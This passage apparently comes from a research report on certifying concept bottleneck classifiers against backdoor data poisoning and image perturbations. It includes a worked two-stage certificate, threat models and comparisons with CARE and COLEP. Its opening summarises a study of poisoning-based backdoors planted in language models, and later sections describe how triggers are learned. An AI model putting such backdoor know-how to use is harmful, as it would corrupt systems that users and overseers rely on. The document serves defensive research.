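*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that backdoors planted only through poisoned labels can't be hidden in the same way. If an attacker can teach a model to recognise triggers from a set of labelled examples, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn to recognise them too, so a rule too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models, using one secret rule that was easy to learn and one that was cryptographically hard. The attacker and the defender succeeded together on the easy rule as the number of examples grew, and both stayed at chance on the hard one.

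For the label head, CAT is close to this setting, since the rule is whether a concept vector contains twenty chosen values. However, Kaneko assumes that the defender already has examples known to carry the trigger, and recovering the rule doesn't prove that any particular prediction is safe. So cryptography isn't what prevents a certificate for poisoned data, though it is still a reason for caution about encoders that others have trained.

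### Is a small label head too simple for a backdoor?

A model can only be backdoored if it is able to learn the attacker's rule on top of the real task. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, call this extra ability memorisation capacity. It is roughly the number of extra sets of inputs, all of which practically never occur in clean data, that a type of model can label in any way while still getting the clean data right. They proved that a backdoor attack exists if the capacity for triggered inputs is above zero, and that no attack of the kind they define can succeed if it is zero.

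Suppose a linear label head classifies birds using two concepts, red wings and a crest. Birds with neither are crows, birds with exactly one are cardinals, and no bird in the clean data has both. An attacker wants the head to classify birds with both as crows. The head adds up a score and predicts "cardinal" if the score is positive. Since either concept alone must raise the score from below zero to above it, having both must raise it further. No linear head can learn this backdoor and still classify the clean birds correctly, so the capacity for this trigger is zero.

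If birds with only a crest were crows instead, the head could give "crest" a large negative weight and classify a bird with both concepts as a crow. The same small head could then fit the backdoor. A model's capacity for a backdoor therefore depends on both its size and the clean data.

The label heads in the CAT experiments were larger than this, with a hidden layer of 512 units that could learn the backdoor in both versions of the example. The 93% attack success rate on CUB shows that such a head has enough capacity to learn the backdoor for at least some target classes, but it is little evidence about linear heads. Even a linear head probably has some spare capacity, because 116 concepts can be combined in vastly more ways than there are training photographs. Calculating that capacity for CUB and AwA would show which concept triggers a linear head can't learn, but nobody seems to have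 done so.

Even a capacity of zero would not certify the whole CBM. False labels could still damage predictions on ordinary photographs, and the image encoder has millions of parameters, more than enough to hold a separate backdoor.

### How few papers address the problem

Very little has been published on these questions. An October 2026 search for preprints posted since the start of 2025 returned four papers, none of which contained a backdoor certificate for CBMs. The closest was *Interpretable but Fragile*, whose certificates cover only changes at test time. A single search can miss relevant work, but the literature review in the April 2026 version of the CAT paper also describes backdoor attacks on CBMs as "uncharted territory".

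## What would a certificate from image to label need?

Nobody seems to have published a certificate that covers a concept bottleneck model (CBM) from the training data and input image to the label, but existing methods supply most of the parts. Such a certificate needs a precise threat model, a proof that most concepts keep their values under attack, and a proof that the label head gives the same label whatever values the other concepts take.

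Three published systems extend guarantees about attribute predictors to the final answer. On animal photographs, one of them certified 61.8% of predictions against a small image change, compared with 36.0% for the best ordinary method. All three cover only changes to the test input, not poisoned training data.

### What the attacker may change

A threat model for a CBM has to specify how many training rows the attacker may alter, and whether the image, the concept annotations and the label in those rows may all change. It also has to limit how much the attacker may change the test image. A limit on changed concepts is not enough, because a deployed CBM takes only images as input.

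Rose and Oprea consider only attackers who rewrite existing rows. Sosnin and colleagues can also cover attackers who add or remove rows, but only by capping each row's influence on every training step, because a single extreme row could otherwise move the parameters by any amount.

The number of rows is a poor measure of an attack when one person controls many of them. A defender who knows who annotated each photograph can put all of one annotator's rows into the same part of the data. A dishonest annotator can then corrupt only one model in a partition vote, however many rows they annotated. This defence fails if one attacker can open many accounts.

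A worker who marks a single concept in every photograph can alter every row of the training data, but only one column. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe the same problem in a sensor network, where an attacker who controls one sensor can alter every training example. A defence against such an attacker has to split the columns, as ConceptGuard does.

Wang and Feizi limit the attacker's time instead. Each training example has a timestamp for when it became available, and the attacker can't set this timestamp directly. The "earliness" of an attack is the time from the first altered example to the end of data collection, and its "duration" is the time from the first altered example to the last. Within those limits, the attacker may alter any number of examples.

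Their defence trains a new model in every period on the most recent data, and the latest models vote. Suppose a hospital trains a model each month on the last three months of x-rays, and the latest 24 models vote. An attack that lasts one month reaches three models, because three training sets contain that month's data. An attack that began within the last six months can reach only the latest six models. Such an attack cannot change the winning label if that label leads by at least seven votes among the other 18 models, or by six if it would win a tie.

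This guarantee covers only the change to the training data, since Wang and Feizi hold the test input fixed. It suits data that keeps arriving, like the news headlines in their benchmark, better than a dataset collected once, like the CUB bird photographs.

### Stage one: certifying each concept

The two-stage certificate below is an illustration, not a published result. It uses a small bird classifier with 12 concepts. The attacker may completely rewrite any two training rows, including the image, annotations and label, and may change the test photograph by a limited amount.

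The defender splits the training rows into nine parts by a permanent row number and trains one concept encoder on each part. For each concept, every encoder predicts yes or no, and the defender takes the majority prediction.

For each concept, the defender then counts the stable votes. A vote is stable if it matches the majority and provably stays the same under every allowed change to the photograph. Randomized smoothing of the photograph can provide that proof.

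Suppose seven of the nine encoders have stable votes for "red wings". The defender counts the other two as votes against. Two altered rows can change the votes of at most two more encoders, which leaves a majority of five to four for "red wings". A third altered row could reverse the result. With nine encoders, a concept therefore needs five stable votes plus one for each altered row.

Splitting the rows does less harm here than in a vote on species, because an encoder can learn "red wings" from every species that has them. A ninth of CUB's training set is 666 photographs, or about three per species. The rarest of the 116 concepts Lai and colleagues used appears in about 4% of the images, so each part would contain around 28 examples of it, which is still few for a deep network.

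Noise-based proofs also carry a small chance of error, which adds up over many claims. Nine encoders and 12 concepts make 108 claims per photograph. For all of them to hold with 99.9% confidence, each needs about 99.999% confidence.

### Stage two: certifying the label

Concepts differ in how stable they are. Suppose that, for one photograph, four of the 12 concepts have nine stable votes, three have eight, two have seven, two have six and one has five. The number of certified concepts then falls as the attacker alters more rows:

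| Altered rows | Stable votes needed | Certified concepts | Possible concept vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 7 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 32 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 256 |

With two altered rows, nine concepts are certain to keep their values. The other three could each be zero or one, which gives eight possible vectors. The label head has to give all eight the same label, say "cardinal".

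The two altered rows may also have corrupted the label head, so each of those eight predictions needs its own certificate against two altered rows. The head could be a nearest-neighbour classifier, which would compare the concept vector with the annotations in the training table and take a vote among the closest rows. "Cardinal" would then need a lead of at least five votes on each of the eight vectors, or four if it wins ties.

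To see why this is enough, let *h*(*D*, *x*) be the concept vector that the nine encoders produce for photograph *x* after training on dataset *D*, and let *f*(*D*, *c*) be the label that a head trained on *D* gives to vector *c*. The whole classifier is *F*(*D*, *x*) = *f*(*D*, *h*(*D*, *x*)). As before, *D*′ is the poisoned dataset and *x*′ is the triggered photograph.

1. By stage one, *h*(*D*′, *x*′) and *h*(*D*, *x*) agree on the nine certified concepts, so both are among the eight vectors.
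2. The clean head gives all eight the same label, so *f*(*D*, *h*(*D*′, *x*′)) = *f*(*D*, *h*(*D*, *x*)).
3. Two altered rows can't change the head's label for any of the eight, so *f*(*D*′, *h*(*D*′, *x*′)) = *f*(*D*, *h*(*D*′, *x*′)).

Together, these steps give *F*(*D*′, *x*′) = *F*(*D*, *x*), which is the full backdoor condition from image to label.

The argument works in both directions, as it does for a partition vote, so the defender can run all the checks on the deployed model and the photograph it received.

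### When the proof holds

The head must receive each concept as exactly zero or one, since small shifts in raw scores could otherwise change the label. It must also learn from the annotations, as in independent training, so that two altered rows change only two rows of its training data. The encoders must not share a pretrained network that the attacker could have poisoned. Training must also be repeatable, as it must be for other defences that vote across partitions.

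Even if all these conditions are met, the certificate covers only two altered rows, far fewer than the roughly 300 that CAT alters on CUB at an injection rate of 5%. Counting dishonest annotators instead of altered rows is more promising. If the defender keeps each annotator's rows in the same part and also uses a partition vote for the head, the same arithmetic covers two dishonest annotators. If each had annotated a whole part, together they could have falsified the rows for 1,332 photographs.

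### Why the certificate is loose

The certificate will fail to certify many predictions that no attack could change, partly because stage one treats each concept separately. It allows for an attacker who alters one pair of rows to attack "red wings" and a different pair to attack "crest", although the attacker can alter only two rows in total.

A tighter version would run both stages for each of the 36 possible pairs of the nine parts. A concept with six stable votes is not certified against two altered rows in the simple version. But it can change only if both altered parts are among its six stable voters, which is true of 15 of the 36 pairs. The defender can treat it as certified for the other 21.

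Stage two is pessimistic too. It lets the three uncertified concepts take any values, though an attacker would need a single photograph that produces a harmful combination, and such a photograph may not exist. An encoder also counts as hostile whenever its stability is unproven, even if no real image change would affect it.

Better counting can't help if two species differ only in the uncertified concepts, because a useful head has to label them differently.

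### A quick check for a linear head

Checking every possible vector soon becomes impractical. If 40 of CUB's 116 concepts were uncertified, there would be about a trillion to check. For a linear head, a single formula replaces all of these checks.

Take the lead of "cardinal" over a rival such as "crow". Let *b* be the difference between their constant terms, *dⱼ* the weight of concept *j* for "cardinal" minus its weight for "crow", and *cⱼ* the concept's value. The smallest possible lead is

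*b* + sum of *dⱼcⱼ* over the certified concepts + sum of min(0, *dⱼ*) over the uncertified concepts.

The last term assumes that every uncertified concept takes whichever value is worse for "cardinal". Suppose the certified concepts and the constant give "cardinal" a lead of 2.0 over "crow", and the three uncertified concepts have differences of 0.8, −0.5 and −0.6. In the worst case the first is zero and the other two are one, so the lead is 2.0 − 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.9, and "cardinal" scores higher than "crow" on all eight vectors. The defender repeats the calculation for each rival, which takes 199 short sums on CUB.

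The formula describes one head with fixed weights, so covering altered training rows takes a further step. One option is to train one linear head on each of the nine parts and count the heads that pass the check against every rival. If seven pass, two altered rows can spoil at most two of them, which leaves five, still a majority of the nine. However, each head is trained on only about three rows per species.

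The interval method of Sosnin and colleagues is another option, and it needs only one head. It gives a range for every weight, so the defender can put the lowest possible values of *b* and each *dⱼ* into the formula. If the result is still positive for every rival, the label is safe from both the altered rows and the uncertified concepts.

### Published systems that join attributes to rules

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2020) already used this two-stage split in *End-to-end Robustness for Sensing-Reasoning Machine Learning Pipelines*. They study systems in which neural networks detect properties and a reasoning component applies rules such as "a cat is an animal". They first bound how far an image change can move each network's output probability, then how far those movements can shift the final answer.

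They also prove that the second bound can be very hard to compute. For Markov logic networks, which attach weights to logical rules, it is at least as hard as summing the weights of every combination of values. A linear head avoids this because each concept contributes a separate term.

Yang and colleagues report certified robustness of over 50% on primate photographs when an attacker makes changes of length up to 0.5 against half of the networks. An attack on a CBM would be harder to withstand, because a CBM predicts every concept from the same altered photograph.

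*COLEP* (Kang, Gürel and colleagues, 2024) is the closest match to the two-stage certificate. It uses randomized smoothing to find a range for the probability of each concept, then a formula to propagate these ranges through the rules to a range for each class.

In one of their examples, an attacker makes a speed-limit sign look like a stop sign to the main classifier, which gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.9. A second network finds no octagon. The rule "a stop sign is an octagon" then lowers the probability to

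0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1*eʷ)

where *w* is the weight of the rule. At a weight of 1.5, the value in the experiments, this is about 0.67. One violated rule therefore weakens the wrong answer without overturning it, which would take a weight above 2.2.

COLEP also gives a different kind of guarantee. It outputs a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time, and its certificate limits how far that percentage can fall under attack, but doesn't prove that a particular photograph's label stays the same. On Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), a newer version of the animal dataset, COLEP used 187 rules. Kang and colleagues report that COLEP has higher certified coverage than an earlier method on AwA2 and two other datasets, with a large advantage for image changes of length 0.5.

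Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *CARE*, certify individual labels. On AwA2, their system has a main classifier for the 50 animals and separate predictors for 85 attributes and 28 broader categories, such as "big cat". A further network combines the outputs using 1,590 rules. Zhang and colleagues add noise to the photograph and count the final labels, so they certify the whole system in one step without certifying any single concept. These are the certified accuracies on 500 test photographs, at each method's best noise level:

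| Length of image change | CARE | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.6% | 84.2% |
| 1.0 | 78.2% | 56.8% |
| 2.0 | 61.8% | 36.0% |

A change of length 2.0 alters a typical colour value in these photographs by about 0.5% of its range. The altered bird photographs in the CAT experiments changed by about 2.4%, so even CARE's larger certificates would not cover changes of that size.

The rules seem to matter, not just the extra training information, because an ordinary network that learned the same attributes as additional outputs reached only 34.0% at length 2.0. CARE also needs many attributes to do well. With ten of its additional predictors it reached 29.2%, below the best other method, and with 50 it reached 49.0%. On the GTSRB traffic signs, CARE's advantage at length 0.4 was small (84.4% against 83.3%).

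CARE and COLEP are not strict CBMs, because in both systems the main classifier predicts directly from the image without using the concepts. All three systems and *Interpretable but Fragile* assume that the attacker acts only at test time. That paper tests only images on which the CBM and an ordinary classifier agree, and uses their shared answer as the reference, so its certificates measure stability and not accuracy. The bottleneck improved the certificates on some tasks but not others, even within one dataset.

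The rules could still help against poisoning. Most of CARE's rules come from a table of 85 attributes for each of the 50 animals, and a person could check its 4,250 entries by hand. A label head built only from such rules would learn nothing from the training rows, so poisoning them couldn't affect it, and stage two would only have to check the eight vectors. Neither CARE nor COLEP is built this way. CARE learns the weights of its rules from data, while COLEP fixes those weights but uses data to set how much to trust each group of rules.

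### Should the explanation have a certificate too?

A certified label can come with a false explanation. In the worked example, the attacker may be able to change all three uncertified concepts, and the certificate guarantees only that the label stays "cardinal".

The attacks of Sinha and colleagues exploit this freedom, so a doctor who relies on a reported bone spur needs more than a certificate for the arthritis grade.

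Stage one already provides most of what is needed. The classifier can show which concepts have a certificate, so a user knows that "red wings" is safe from the attack and "crest" may not be. Certifying the whole explanation means certifying all 12 concepts, which is harder than certifying the label but leaves stage two only one concept vector to check. In the example, all 12 can be certified only if the attacker alters no training rows.

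A certified concept can still be wrong, so the useful measure is the share of concept values that are both correct and certified. Sinha and colleagues found that concepts were easier to attack after joint training than after sequential training, which is another reason to train the encoders separately from the head.

### What happens when a person corrects a concept

If a user corrects one of the three uncertified concepts, the new vector is still one of the eight, so the label and its certificate still hold. If the user corrects a certified concept, the new vector is outside the eight, so the old certificate no longer applies and the defender has to repeat stage two with the new value.

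User corrections can also strengthen a certificate. If the user reliably fills in one of the three uncertified concepts, only four vectors remain, and a second answer leaves two. When a label just misses certification, the system could ask about the uncertified concept that reduces the lead most. Corrections help only if the user would give the same answer for the original photograph as for the altered one. That assumption is reasonable for faint pixel changes but less so for objects placed in the scene.

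The two-stage certificate restricts users less than ConceptGuard does, because correcting a single certified concept may still change the label.

However, an interface for corrections gives an attacker direct access to the concept vector. Lai and colleagues had to assume this access in the main CAT experiments, but a dishonest employee could use the interface to type in the trigger values. A threat model for such a system should therefore also limit how many concepts a user may overwrite. With a linear head, the defender can subtract the largest losses that this many changes could cause.

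### What a paper should report

A paper that claims a certificate should report certified accuracy for a range of attack budgets, which the ConceptGuard paper does not do. A single number is not enough when an attack has several parts, because a model may withstand two altered training rows alone and an altered photograph alone, but not both together. Rose and Oprea therefore study the whole region of budgets that a certificate covers. For a CBM, even a small table with altered rows down the side and image changes along the top would be informative.

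The paper should also say which clean dataset the guarantee refers to, and whether its labels are correct, which the ConceptGuard paper leaves unclear.

Experiments should include attacks within and beyond the certified size. An attack within that size should not change a certified label. If one does, the proof or the code has an error or, for a noise-based certificate, a rare statistical failure has occurred. Larger attacks show how quickly the protection fades. Every CUB trigger reported in the ConceptGuard paper was far beyond the certified size, so those tests could not reveal a mistake in the theorem.

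Some of the attacks should target the defence itself. Kang and colleagues attacked their complete system, including the rules, and coverage stayed above the 90% target. In their main test of CARE, Zhang and colleagues attacked only the main classifier, then ran the altered images through the full system. CARE still classified 68.6% of the animal photographs correctly after changes of length 3.0, but an attack on all its parts might reduce accuracy further.

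An attacker facing the two-stage certificate would look for a photograph that changes the concepts with the fewest stable votes, and would place the altered rows in the parts whose encoders cast those votes. A test of the certificate should run from image to label and compare the results with those of a cleanly trained model, which the CAT paper does not do.

Repeated runs matter because small differences between models can be due to chance. In *Interpretable but Fragile*, the CBM changed its label more often than the ordinary classifier at every attack size on CUB, but only one of those differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

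Finally, a paper should state how much computation training and each certificate require. In the worked example, making 10,000 noisy copies of a photograph, the number used for CARE, would require 90,000 encoder runs per prediction. CARE appears to use 114 separate networks on AwA2, so the same number of copies would require more than a million runs. A vote among models trained on different features can need much less computation. Hammoudeh and Lowd report that theirs is up to 3,000 times as fast as randomised ablation, which may need 100,000 evaluations to certify one prediction.
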